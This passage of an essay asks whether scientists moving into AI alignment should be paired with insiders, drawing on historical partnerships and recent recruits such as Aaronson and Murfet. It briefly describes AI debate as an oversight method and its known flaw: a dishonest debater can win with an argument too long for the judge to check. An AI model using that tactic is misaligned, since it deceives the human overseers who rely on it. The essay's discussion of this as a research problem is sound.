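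Dividing the tasks is harder, because research changes direction. Cummings and Kiesler, in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, point out that an important discovery may require scientists to change their goals, tasks or collaborators, and that each change creates new coordination problems. Adjusting may be difficult in a large project with a detailed plan. Two people can redivide the work quickly, which gives pairs an advantage over larger teams, although larger teams seem to produce more novel papers.

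#### Earlier collaboration

Cummings and Kiesler also found, in a 2008 study of 3,911 pairs of collaborators, that having worked together before reduced the barriers to working across distances and disciplines. Leahey and colleagues' results on output and the joint grant applications at Harvard are consistent with this.

Selection surely explains part of this, since people who work badly together tend not to do it again. Even so, a partnership that has already worked well is less risky than a new one.

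The mathematician may already have a partner of this kind. A former student or co-author who moved into alignment five years ago would know the field, understand her geometry and already know how to communicate with her. But a former student may find it hard to tell an eminent supervisor that her idea is wrong, which is one of the main things the funder wants an insider to do.

If she has no such contact, the funder could start with a small joint project of a few months, so that the two find out whether they can work together before the funder commits to three years. Because such a trial would be unfair to a partnership that starts slowly, the funder should judge whether the two understand each other rather than how much they have produced.

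### Programmes built on pairing

Some American programmes offer much more than an evening poster session. The K25 award from the National Institutes of Health supports people trained in quantitative subjects such as physics or engineering while they learn biomedical research under a mentor, usually for three to five years. The National Cancer Institute's Physical Sciences–Oncology Centers, which began in 2009, brought physicists, mathematicians and engineers together with cancer researchers.

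Neither programme assigned partners at random, so even if members did very well, that wouldn't show that their partners had helped. People who win a K25 award were chosen over other applicants and would probably have done better than them even without the award. The award also pays for time away from other duties, which might help more than the mentor.

Comparing the winners with applicants who just missed an award would deal with the first problem, since the two groups should be about equally good. It wouldn't deal with the second, because the losing applicants would get neither the money nor the mentor. Some would also find a mentor on their own, which would make mentoring look less useful than it is. The cancer centres are even harder to evaluate, because each one changed many things at once, from who shared a laboratory to which projects got money.

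A funder could learn more by giving everyone who moves into the field the same grant and randomly choosing who also gets a share of an insider's time. The sample size needed depends on how the funder measures success. If a partner raised the chance of a hit paper from 2.6% to 5%, as in the earlier invented example, the trial would need about 1,000 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ratings from experts who read the work closely would contain more information about each project. If a partner raised the average rating by half a standard deviation, 63 people in each group would be enough.

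That is still a lot of people for a young field. The Alignment Project's first round led to 60 grants, so recruiting that many would take just over two rounds of that size, even if every grant went to someone from another field. Several funders could run the trial together. The experts judging the papers shouldn't know which projects had a partner, so the funders would need to remove names and acknowledgements.

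The trial would also need to measure the insiders' own research. Otherwise, a successful trial might show only that switchers do better when someone else gives up time to help them. If there are more willing insiders than places, the funders could choose partners at random, then compare the partners' own research with that of the insiders who were not chosen.

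## Histories of individual partnerships

Without a trial of that kind, the most detailed evidence on how a switcher and an insider work together comes from histories of particular partnerships. They can show how pairing works but not how often it succeeds, because people mostly remember the successes. Hindsight also makes the successes look tidier than they were. Eric Lander, a mathematician who became a leading geneticist, remarks in an interview quoted in *Eric Lander* (2014) that people live their lives forwards but tell them backwards, so everything seems to have been converging.

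### The Alvarezes and the clay layer

In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying limestone near Gubbio, Italy, that had once been seabed. The older rock was full of fossil foraminifera, which are tiny single-celled sea creatures. Above it lay a centimetre of clay with no fossils, and the foraminifera in the rock above the clay were smaller and less varied. The clay dated from about 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. According to *The Day the Mesozoic Died*, Walter wanted to know how quickly the change had happened and how long the clay had taken to form. His father, Luis, a particle physicist with a Nobel prize, suggested a way to measure both.

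Physics Today's *Walter Alvarez* also credits Walter with the question and Luis with the method. But LBL News Magazine (1979), which Luis's laboratory published, credits Luis with both. That account is the earliest, though it quotes Luis but not Walter. In either version, the question depended on Walter's knowledge of the rocks.

Luis's method used iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites. Dust from meteorites falls at a known rate, so the iridium in a layer could act as a clock:

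years to form = iridium in the layer / iridium that falls each year

If each square centimetre of the clay held 50 units of iridium, for example, and 0.01 units fell on it each year, the clay would have taken 5,000 years to form. Luis later learned that this idea was 25 years old and that other scientists had already used it. His ignorance did no harm, and an expert who told him the method was old might have discouraged him.

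Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, two nuclear chemists at Luis's laboratory, measured the iridium. They found 25 times the normal amount relative to other elements. One possible explanation was that iridium had fallen at its usual rate while the clay built up 25 times more slowly than usual. Luis couldn't rule this out, but Walter had dated the rocks using reversals of the Earth's magnetic field, and his record showed no significant slowdown. Without that record, they might have concluded that the clay had taken a very long time to form.

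The extra iridium therefore probably came from space. According to a popular theory, a nearby exploding star caused the extinction. The explosion should also have left plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years, so about 57% of it (2^(−65/80)) should have survived the 65 million years since. Asaro and Michel could have detected a tenth of the expected amount, but they found none. The iridium also had the same mix of isotopes as material from the solar system.

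Two chemists, Asaro and Michel, saved the Alvarezes from what could have been their biggest mistake, though neither was an expert on extinctions. They ran one of the few laboratories in the world that could make the measurements, and the Alvarezes could simply go and see them. The expert in the new field usually supplies the contacts, but here they came largely from the researcher who had changed field.

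Walter joined the Berkeley faculty in 1977, and the four scientists published their asteroid theory in 1980. That was fast, partly because Walter and his father didn't have to spend the first year learning to talk to each other.

According to Linda Hall Library's *Luis Alvarez*, palaeontologists strongly resisted the theory. Having a geologist, Walter, on the team didn't prevent this, perhaps because he was an insider in the study of rocks but not of extinctions. Linda Hall Library's *Walter Alvarez* says opinion turned after 1991, when scientists identified a crater of the right size and age at Chicxulub, in Mexico. Luis had died three years earlier. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* dates modern research on mass extinctions to the 1980 paper. A funder who had judged the work after three or even ten years would have found a bitter dispute.

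### West, Brown and Enquist

Biologists have known since the 1930s that an animal's metabolic rate, the rate at which it uses energy, rises roughly with its mass to the power of 3/4. An animal twice as heavy as another uses only about 2^0.75 = 1.68 times as much energy. Several other traits follow similar rules. Lifespan rises with mass to the power of 1/4, and heart rate falls by the same factor. A mammal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore lives about ten times as long with a heart that beats a tenth as fast, so both have about the same number of heartbeats in a lifetime.

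Geoffrey West was a particle physicist at Los Alamos who had worked with scaling laws for years. He had begun to think about biology, but only as a hobby, when the ecologist James Brown phoned him. Cartlidge, in *Yeah, but what about the crayfish?*, reports that a mutual acquaintance had recommended West. In Discover's *Geoffrey West Finds the Physical Laws Embedded in Human Cities*, West says that Brown was already looking for a physicist to work with.

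West, Brown and Brown's student Brian Enquist met every Friday from nine in the morning until about three in the afternoon, and took about a year to find their explanation. Each meeting took up about 15% of a 40-hour week. Over the year, the meetings alone took roughly 900 hours of their combined time (3 people × 6 hours × 50 weeks). Brown and West were each running a large research group as well.

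Their theory concerns the network of vessels that carries blood to an animal's cells. It makes three assumptions:

- the network reaches every part of the body;
- the smallest vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in every species;
- the network wastes as little energy as possible.

Since all capillaries are alike, an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to the number it has, N. Suppose each vessel splits into n smaller ones. The first assumption makes each vessel n^(1/3) times as long as its branches. The third makes its cross-section equal to that of all its branches combined, at least in the larger vessels. Working back from the capillaries, the aorta is N^(1/3) times as long as a capillary and has N times the cross-section, so it has N^(4/3) times the volume. The total volume of blood also grows as N^(4/3). It is proportional to body mass, M, so M is proportional to N^(4/3),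 and N to M^(3/4).

This is a physicist's argument, but it depends on facts about animals, such as the constant size of capillaries. The published accounts don't record a particular error that Brown or Enquist caught, but West recalls that they patiently taught him physiology and evolution, which were foreign to him, and that the three of them tried many ideas that failed. Brown said in Symmetry's *The scale of things* that West's knowledge of biology made his work realistic. West thinks physicists who find a biological problem interesting shouldn't work on it alone. He compares a good collaboration to a marriage in 1901, when divorce was very unlikely.

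Biologists were much more divided over the theory, even though two of its authors were ecologists. Richard Dawkins praised its power, and some referees were delighted. Others dismissed it or asked about exceptions, including the crayfish of Cartlidge's title. Some of the doubts concern the 3/4 law itself. In 2003 the biologists Craig White and Roger Seymour reported that the exponent for mammals at rest is closer to 2/3. At 2/3, a mammal 10,000 times as heavy as another would use about 460 times as much energy, instead of 1,000 times. Undark's *Collaboration and tribalism in science* describes traditional ecologists as dissatisfied with models that ignore the differences between species.

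West and Enquist were still publishing together in 2024, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *To accelerate biosphere science, reconnect three scientific cultures* (2024). Their long partnership suggests the ecologists did more than keep West from making beginner's mistakes, though friendship may also explain why it lasted.

### Lander and Botstein

In 1978 the geneticist David Botstein was helping to review graduate students' work at a ski resort in Utah. One student had linked an inherited disease to variable immune-system proteins. Botstein told Gitschier (2006), in *Willing to Do the Math*, that while defending the student he realized the approach could be made general. With enough variable markers across the human genome, researchers could roughly locate any gene by checking which markers relatives inherited along with a trait. By the end of the day, he and a colleague, Ronald Davis,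 had outlined what became a famous 1980 paper.

Botstein worked mostly on yeast and bacteria, so he was not a typical insider in human genetics. He recalls that human geneticists took a very long time to understand the idea, and that the National Institutes of Health turned down his request for money. *The Gene Wars*, a history of the Human Genome Project, confirms that the agency gave the mapping effort little support.

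Many common diseases involve several genes, and mapping those genes required mathematics that Botstein didn't have. He asked around, and people directed him to Lander, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Eric Lander*. In Academy of Achievement's *Eric S. Lander, Ph.D*, Lander remembers meeting Botstein by chance one Tuesday afternoon in 1985. Both accounts may be right, since Lander may not have known that Botstein was looking for him. Botstein says they had worked out a lot within a week.

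But Lander had been preparing for that week for years. After a doctorate in pure mathematics, he taught managerial economics at Harvard Business School and sat in on a biology course. He then spent a couple of years cloning genes in a Harvard laboratory in his spare time, and took a leave of absence to work with geneticists who studied worms. He was often depressed about having thrown away a good career in mathematics. A geometer who has never trained a neural network probably wouldn't have as good a first week with an alignment researcher.

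#### What the mathematics added

*Mapping Mendelian Factors Underlying Quantitative Traits Using RFLP Linkage Maps* (Lander and Botstein, 1989) deals with traits that vary by degree, such as the weight of a tomato. Geneticists used to cross two strains and check one marker at a time, comparing offspring that had inherited different versions of it. If a gene lies some distance from the marker, the two are sometimes inherited separately. If this happens with probability θ, the gene's effect appears to be only 1 − 2θ times its true size, and detecting it takes 1/(1 − 2θ)² times as many offspring. If θ = 0.1, the effect looks 20% too small and the experiment needs 56% more offspring.

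The old method also produced false positives. Geneticists accepted a 5% risk of a false positive for each marker, but they tested many markers. With 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

Lander and Botstein's solution was to use the markers on either side of each gap to estimate where in the gap a gene might lie. They scored each position by

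LOD = log₁₀(probability of the data with a gene there / probability without one)

A LOD score of 3 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the gene is there than if it is not. They also calculated how high the score must be to keep false positives rare across the whole genome. Human geneticists already used LOD scores, and Botstein had known about them since at least 1978. So Botstein, the insider, knew a tool that suited the problem, and his mathematician partner could extend it.

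In this case the insiders made the error we know about, and the researcher who had changed fields helped correct it. The two also wanted other geneticists to be able to use the result, so their paper includes graphs that show how many offspring to breed, and experimenters don't need to follow the proofs.

#### Getting a hearing

Botstein also helped Lander a good deal outside mathematics. He took him to a conference in Helsinki and got him invited to speak at another, where Lander joined a debate about the genome project and impressed some senior scientists. He also recommended him for a fellowship at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre near MIT. When Lander worried that nobody would hire someone so unlike a normal molecular biologist, Botstein told him that being different was his advantage.

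By about 1989, both Harvard and MIT had offered Lander tenure in biology. The method also caught on, and *Statistical Methods for Mapping Multiple QTL* (Zou and Zeng, 2008) treats the 1989 paper as the starting point for the later work it reviews. The timing helped, because geneticists no longer doubted Botstein's basic idea when Lander arrived. Researchers had convinced them in 1983 by using a marker to locate the gene for Huntington's disease.

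Lander also worked on the first genetic map of the whole human genome, which the company Collaborative Research announced in 1987. Until then researchers could map only three or four markers at a time, partly because the number of possible orders along a chromosome rises from 12 for four markers to about 1.8 million for ten. Lander and Philip Green, another mathematician who had moved into biology, each wrote software to deal with this. Rival scientists complained that the map was incomplete, and about a quarter of its markers had come from other groups.

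Later accounts have embellished the story. The Daily Princetonian's *Lander '78 leads genomics research* (2005) claims that Lander and Botstein worked nonstop for a few weeks and formulated what became the Human Genome Project. According to *The Gene Wars*, the project grew out of separate proposals to sequence the genome, in which this kind of mapping was at best an afterthought.

### Robert May on his own

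Robert May was already a professor of theoretical physics in Sydney when he took up ecology around 1970. Many ecologists then believed that ecosystems with more species were more stable. May tested this in a two-page paper he published alone in *Nature* in 1972.

He imagined an ecosystem of S species in which any species affects any other with probability C. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Left to itself, each population returns to its normal level at a rate of 1. May argued that a large ecosystem of this kind will almost certainly recover from a small disturbance if

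σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly won't if the left-hand side is greater than 1. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.5, the limit is 50 species, since 0.2 × √(50 × 0.5) = 1. Adding species therefore makes a random ecosystem less stable.

May talked to ecologists, including Robert MacArthur at Princeton, and moved to a post there in 1973, but he didn't need a partner to do the work. Ecologists had already stated the question clearly, physicists had developed the mathematics of large random systems, and anyone with the right training could check his reasoning.

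May couldn't determine from the mathematics how closely real ecosystems resemble random ones. They don't resemble them closely, and he concluded that diverse ecosystems must have some special structure that keeps them stable. His paper succeeded in changing the question ecologists asked. They have argued about that structure ever since, and working on it has required people who know real ecosystems.

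### Pauling, Cameron and vitamin C

The chemist Linus Pauling had won two Nobel prizes when he began working with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, in the early 1970s. Cameron had a theory about how tumours spread and thought that large doses of vitamin C might slow them. In 1976 they published a comparison of 100 of Cameron's terminal cancer patients, who had taken vitamin C, with 1,000 similar patients from the hospital's records, who had not. The patients who took vitamin C had lived, on average, more than four times as long after doctors judged them untreatable.

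Nobody had assigned the patients at random, and doctors could have made that judgement at different stages of the disease. Suppose two patients both die 200 days after diagnosis, but one doctor gives up on the first after 50 days and another gives up on the second after 150. Counted from the day the doctor gave up, the first seems to survive three times as long (150 days against 50), though both lived equally long after diagnosis.

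The Mayo Clinic ran a randomized trial with 150 patients and reported in 1979 that vitamin C had made no difference. Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought would stop the vitamin from working. The clinic ran a second trial with 100 patients who had not had chemotherapy, and again found no benefit. Pauling rejected that trial too. Both trials gave vitamin C by mouth, and later researchers have reconsidered whether injecting it might help. But the comparison behind the claim of a fourfold gain in survival was not sound enough to support it.

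Pauling's partner, Cameron, was an insider who knew far more than he did about treating cancer. But designing a fair comparison is a different skill, and Cameron already believed in the treatment. A statistician with no opinion about vitamin C would have been more useful.

### Comparing the five cases

| Switcher | Where the problem came from | What the switcher added | What guarded against errors | Time to the main result | Reception |
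|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Alvarez | His son's rocks | A way to measure time, and access to chemists | Magnetic dating and chemical tests | About three years | Resisted for a decade, then accepted |
| West | An old puzzle that Brown was also working on | Network mathematics | Weekly arguments with two ecologists | About a year | Still disputed |
| Lander | Botstein's mapping project | Statistics for many markers | Explicit calculation of false positives | A week for the first ideas, four years for the 1989 paper | Widely adopted |
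| May | A debate among ecologists | Mathematics of random systems | Reasoning that others could check | About two years | Influential, though its relevance to real ecosystems was debated |
| Pauling | Cameron's theory of cancer | Chemistry and fame | Very little before publication | About five years | Two trials found no benefit |

In the three successful partnerships, the insider had a problem he couldn't solve and had found, or was at least looking for, someone with the right skill. The funder in the alignment example instead has a mathematician and needs to find a problem. If no alignment researcher is stuck on anything that geometry might help with, it is better to learn this before spending three years' salary.

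None of the three insiders was defending his field's usual view of the problem. Walter Alvarez wasn't a palaeontologist, Botstein had failed to interest human geneticists in his idea, and Brown wanted general laws in a subject where researchers often distrust them. This fits the evidence that newcomers are reluctant to challenge a field's leading figures. But Cameron was unorthodox too, so an insider's openness to strange ideas isn't enough. The Alvarezes also had colleagues who tried to disprove an attractive theory before anyone published it.

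Luis Alvarez, West and Pauling were all well into their careers, so their cases are the closest to that of an eminent mathematician changing field. West spent every Friday for a year being taught biology, and Alvarez let chemists test his ideas in ways that could have embarrassed him. Pauling, the most eminent of the three, kept defending his conclusion after two trials had contradicted it. A funder can't easily tell in advance which of them a recruit will resemble. A short trial project would give the insider several chances to tell the recruit that she is wrong, and the funder could ask the insider how the recruit responded.

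## Established scientists in AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that hiring eminent scientists from other fields to work on alignment would probably waste money. In *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he argues that a funder who paid a group of them $5 million each shouldn't expect great alignment work. He writes that these scientists made their names in fields where people quickly find out which results are good. They may not do equally well without that feedback, and some may have chosen their fields because success there is easy to see. In alignment, he thinks, they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie, and they couldn't tell good work from bad. Their funders couldn't either, unless Yudkowsky evaluated everything for them, which he says he doesn't have the stamina to do.

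Yudkowsky has almost as little faith in the people who already work on AI safety as he has in the mathematician. He thinks that nearly all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field couldn't recognize real progress if it happened. He also doesn't know how to train anyone to notice fatal difficulties unprompted. If he is right, a partner from the field couldn't supply the judgement that the mathematician lacks.

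He still sees some value in talent from other fields. He gives better odds to very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially if they are in their twenties. In his picture of a world that survives, half of the people going into string theory move to alignment instead and make real progress.

Yudkowsky would have a little more hope if funders kept large rewards, promised to anyone who produces good work, separate from advance payments to people who seem likely to produce it. With rewards, funders don't have to predict who will succeed, but someone still has to recognize good work. Rewards also suit a salaried professor better than a 25-year-old with rent to pay, so the young recruits Yudkowsky favours would probably need money in advance.

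### Can anyone tell good work from bad?

Paul Christiano, who moved from quantum computing to alignment and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the main difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. In other fields, people often choose problems that are just within reach, but nobody has made sure that alignment is such a problem.

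However, he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before the stakes become extreme. For example, they can already study small models of alignment failures. He also points out that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He gives little weight to MIRI's lack of success, because people have put so little work into alignment overall and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

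Christiano doesn't directly answer the point about eminent recruits, but his reply suggests a more hopeful view of them. If experiments can show that an idea fails, the mathematician and her funder can find this out without asking Yudkowsky. But Christiano cautions that researchers won't get clear evidence about which small models resemble the real problem, so the mathematician could get a clear answer from a model that doesn't.

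An insider is probably most useful if the truth lies between these two views. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten of the mathematician's ideas is good. If the insider's judgement is no better than a coin toss, an idea she approves still has a 10% chance of being good. If a quick experiment could show whether an idea is good, the mathematician could run it without her. But suppose experiments are slow, and the insider approves 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, she would approve 8 good ones and 18 bad ones, so an idea she approves would have a 31% chance of being good (8 out of 26), up from 10%.

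Geoffrey Irving wants to recruit outsiders but give them guidance. In August 2025, he invited complexity theorists and others who had never worked on AI safety to meet people who had (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its alignment team finds problems for newcomers by sketching an argument that a system would be safe, looking for holes in the argument, and trying to turn each hole into a well-defined problem for an existing field. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* says the Alignment Project should also help researchers see how their work fits with other people's. This approach gives newcomers less help than a partner would, but more than a grant or a prize alone.

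### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who has spent most of his career on quantum computing. Before he joined OpenAI in 2022, readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on, because he had a terrible record with topics he merely felt he should work on. Aaronson explains in *OpenAI!* that Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and recruited him.

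Aaronson shared Yudkowsky's concern about feedback but drew a different conclusion from it. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Aaronson (2023) wrote that scientists usually need either data or a clear mathematical theory to learn when they are wrong. Alignment had lacked both until very recently, so he thought it was an exciting time to join.

Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas for one year, which he later extended to two. He worked mostly from home and kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre. He could ask several insiders for help, including Irving and Christiano. Christiano had been his undergraduate student at MIT, so Aaronson already had the kind of partner that a newcomer usually lacks.

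#### A watermark for AI text

Aaronson's best-known result from this time is a way to mark text so that people can tell an AI model wrote it. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random pick with the output of a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the text is just as good, but someone with the key can detect a statistical pattern in it. Aaronson brought a standard tool from cryptography to people who didn't usually use it.

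OpenAI never used the watermarking method. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the company worried that customers would dislike watermarks and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind has put a very similar method into its Gemini models. Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues also told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about catching students who cheat. He thinks the work raises the deeper question of whether developers can mark an AI system so that its outputs always remain recognizable.

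OpenAI's alignment team most wanted Aaronson to work on proof checking, hoping that famous theorems in complexity theory would show how a weak but trustworthy checker could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Aaronson saw an obvious difficulty. The theorems apply only to statements already in mathematical form, and putting "this AI will do what I want" into that form may be most of the problem. His best-known result at OpenAI came from watermarking, which was not one of the three projects he listed before he started.

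OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson calls them the two central people who recruited him. His leave was about to end, but a researcher with years left on a contract would have lost both of the people who recruited her.

#### A question from a former student

Aaronson has since worked on a question that Christiano posed at ARC about neural networks that take 2n bits as input and output n numbers. If n = 10, there are about a million possible inputs. In a random network, each of the ten numbers is as likely to be negative as positive, so about one input in 1,024, or roughly 1,000 inputs in total, makes all ten negative. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if no input did.

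Christiano conjectures that if a neural network never produces an all-negative output, this coincidence always has a reason, in the sense that a short proof would convince a checker with, say, 99% confidence. An all-negative output stands for catastrophic behaviour, so the question is whether someone who can look inside a network could explain why it never behaves catastrophically. Aaronson is sceptical but likes the question because it has an answer.

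He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, haven't settled it. They did work out which random networks it makes sense to ask about. In some networks, almost every input gives the same output, so the two cases are usually impossible to tell apart. Aaronson and Dunbar showed that very wide networks avoid this if and only if the function that each unit applies to its input has an average of zero over normally distributed inputs. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so it fails the test, but subtracting 0.40 from it fixes the problem. (Aaronson's write-up subtracts 1/√π, which seems to be a slip.)

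Here the insider did what Irving recommends and stated a problem in the language of the recruit's field. The recruit then proved a theorem that insiders hadn't. It is much less clear whether the theorem will ever make an AI system safer.

Aaronson says that after a few years he still has no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might help. This gives Yudkowsky some support. But Aaronson had avoided the subject for 15 years, partly because he couldn't see anything useful to do, and he now calls that a huge mistake. He credits Christiano and others with laying the foundations of a theory he could add to.

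Aaronson now leads a group in Texas, with a grant of $1.65 million over three years, according to Good Ventures. He writes in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that he wants it to be a "consulting shop" to which alignment researchers can bring theoretical problems. Many researchers could then each spend a few hours explaining a problem, without any of them needing to become his partner.

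### Daniel Murfet and Timaeus

Daniel Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had spent decades on algebraic geometry and related subjects. He became interested in neural networks while engineers were making rapid progress with them, and wanted to study them with the mathematics he already knew. He found a way to do this in a book by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, though he thought the idea was crazy when he first opened the book. He told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that he cared about Watanabe's theory before he cared about alignment.

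Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask what the theory had to offer alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email. When Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think it was useful for alignment. But he read more of the alignment literature and changed his mind. By mid-2023 he had outlined a way to study how structure develops in a neural network, by analogy with developmental biology. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed the idea with him.

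Murfet found the answer to the insider's question himself, and nobody steered him towards a standard problem. The insider mainly helped at this stage by being persistent, which took very little time. Murfet also talked a good deal about alignment with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student. In both his case and Aaronson's, a former student knew more about alignment than the professor.

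#### What the geometry measures

Many settings of a network's weights can give almost the same behaviour. Watanabe's theory describes how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as the demands on them become stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best, then for small ε it shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a network has just two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its error is w₁² + w₂². Demanding an error 100 times smaller shrinks the area of acceptable settings to a hundredth of what it was, so λ = 1. If the error is only w₁², the second weight makes no difference. The area then shrinks only to a tenth, so λ = 1/2. In real networks the good settings form much more complicated shapes, which is why an algebraic geometer has something to offer.

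Researchers can estimate λ near a network's current settings as it trains. A sudden change may show that the network has begun to solve its task differently, even if its outputs look much the same. Timaeus, a research organisation that started in 2023 with Murfet as research director, set out to develop this approach. Its researchers have detected such changes in models with up to 7 billion parameters, according to *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland discusses using a refined version of λ to find a new circuit, a group of parts that work together on a task, in language models.

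Murfet said in 2024 that doubts about the proposal had been appropriate a year earlier, but that it had since become much less speculative. He was more cautious about what he considers the core problem, which is that training a model to behave well may leave shallower traces than training it to be capable, so the good behaviour could break first in unfamiliar situations. He had an account of how the theory might help with this, but said the account didn't yet have much support.

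Murfet gave up a tenured job to work at Timaeus, and in 2026 he and Irving were among the founders of a larger nonprofit, Resolution. In its launch announcement, Resolution suggests that Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for. The assessment is candid, but it comes from people who work on the theory and want to raise money for it.

Murfet's case is the most encouraging for the funder, but he had a big head start on the mathematician. He was already a programmer and had been studying learning theory before anyone persuaded him to work on alignment. He also kept using geometry. This fits the earlier guess that researchers do best when they take what they know to a new audience instead of starting again with an unfamiliar literature.

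### Complexity theorists and debate

Irving's work on debate started from the problem that people will increasingly need to judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. Developers train the systems to win, and hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth. The idea comes from complexity theory, where a checker with limited computing power can verify the answers to extremely hard problems by questioning a powerful but untrustworthy prover.

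At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested the idea on people. Pairs of debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed flaws in the rules until she reached one she couldn't fix. In a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Irving told Reed that this flaw let a dishonest debater win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was.

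Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong. If the honest debater can't tell which, and may challenge only one, she has a 0.5% chance of finding the error. The judge can't distrust all arguments this long, because some true claims also need long arguments.

The complexity theorist Jonah Brown-Cohen and the game theorist Georgios Piliouras have since worked with Irving on debates that an honest debater can provably win without needing far more computation than a dishonest one. The proofs rely on assumptions that real arguments may not satisfy, and Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution to the problem Barnes had found. Here, as in the search for the Alvarezes' asteroid, the people who could run a test kept everyone else from making a mistake.

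A theorist who worked alone from the original description of debate might have proved theorems that implicitly assumed this flaw didn't exist. That is a good reason to have an insider nearby during the work. But once Barnes had found the flaw, it was easy to state mathematically, so Irving could also have written it down for any theorist to read.

### Programmes and recent recruits

The Alignment Project's applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals, and its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans, including their explanations of how the research would make AI safer. This takes less of insiders' time than pairing, but spending an hour assessing each of the roughly 800 first applications would alone take one person about 20 working weeks.

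Some of the 60 grants went to senior researchers. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, will study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. One of their questions is what happens when a system, unlike a person, can deliberately forget things. Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict. Both projects seem to be led by experts who brought their own methods and chose their own colleagues, rather than by a newcomer paired with an alignment researcher. The Institute has not yet announced any research results from the grants.

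Programmes that provide closer mentoring mostly take people earlier in their careers. MATS pairs students and other early-career researchers with mentors for a few months. ARC offers ten-week visits, mainly to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with a strong background in mathematics, and hopes to offer permanent jobs to those who fit in well. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has a six-week residency for mathematicians. All of these resemble the short trial project a funder might try with the mathematician.

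Results from mentoring programmes for students would be hard to apply to an established scientist. A student has less to unlearn and more years to use new knowledge, while a professor may find it harder to take advice from a mentor half her age. Programmes are also likely to measure success by how many participants go on to work in the field, which shows that they recruit well but not that mentors improve anyone's research.

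In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes a machine-learning professor who compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Tsimerman is the kind of genius Yudkowsky had in mind, but he doesn't seem like someone who came for the money, since the year before he had co-written a paper on ways that AI could kill most or all of humanity. It is too early to know what he will produce.

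### How well the wider evidence transfers

Most of the evidence on pairing comes from older fields, especially biomedicine, and alignment differs from them in several ways that affect how much an insider helps.

#### A young field with short records

AI alignment is a young field, so a newcomer has less to catch up on, which weakens the case for pairing. Insiders also have short records, which makes it harder to choose a good partner. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of a very good researcher's papers are hits, compared with 10% of an ordinary researcher's. If each has written 50 papers, the ordinary researcher has only about a 10% chance of having at least as many hits. If each has written ten, the chance is about 38%. A funder who chooses a newcomer's partner by looking at alignment papers may therefore often choose the wrong one. Even a long record can be a poor guide if the field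 changes direction, as it did when deep learning became dominant.

#### Insiders who disagree

Irving told Reed that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, were already disagreeing in 2018 or 2019 about whether AI models that behave well will keep doing so as they become more capable. Amodei was more optimistic. Irving's doubts come partly from his work at DeepMind on a model that had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems.

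An alignment researcher who works with the mathematician will probably pass on his own side of disputes like this. He may also be wrong in ways he recognizes only later. When Irving left DeepMind in 2023, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fit better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on the blinders he acquired by working at such companies. A newcomer who took his advice in 2023 might have spent the next few years in the wrong place.

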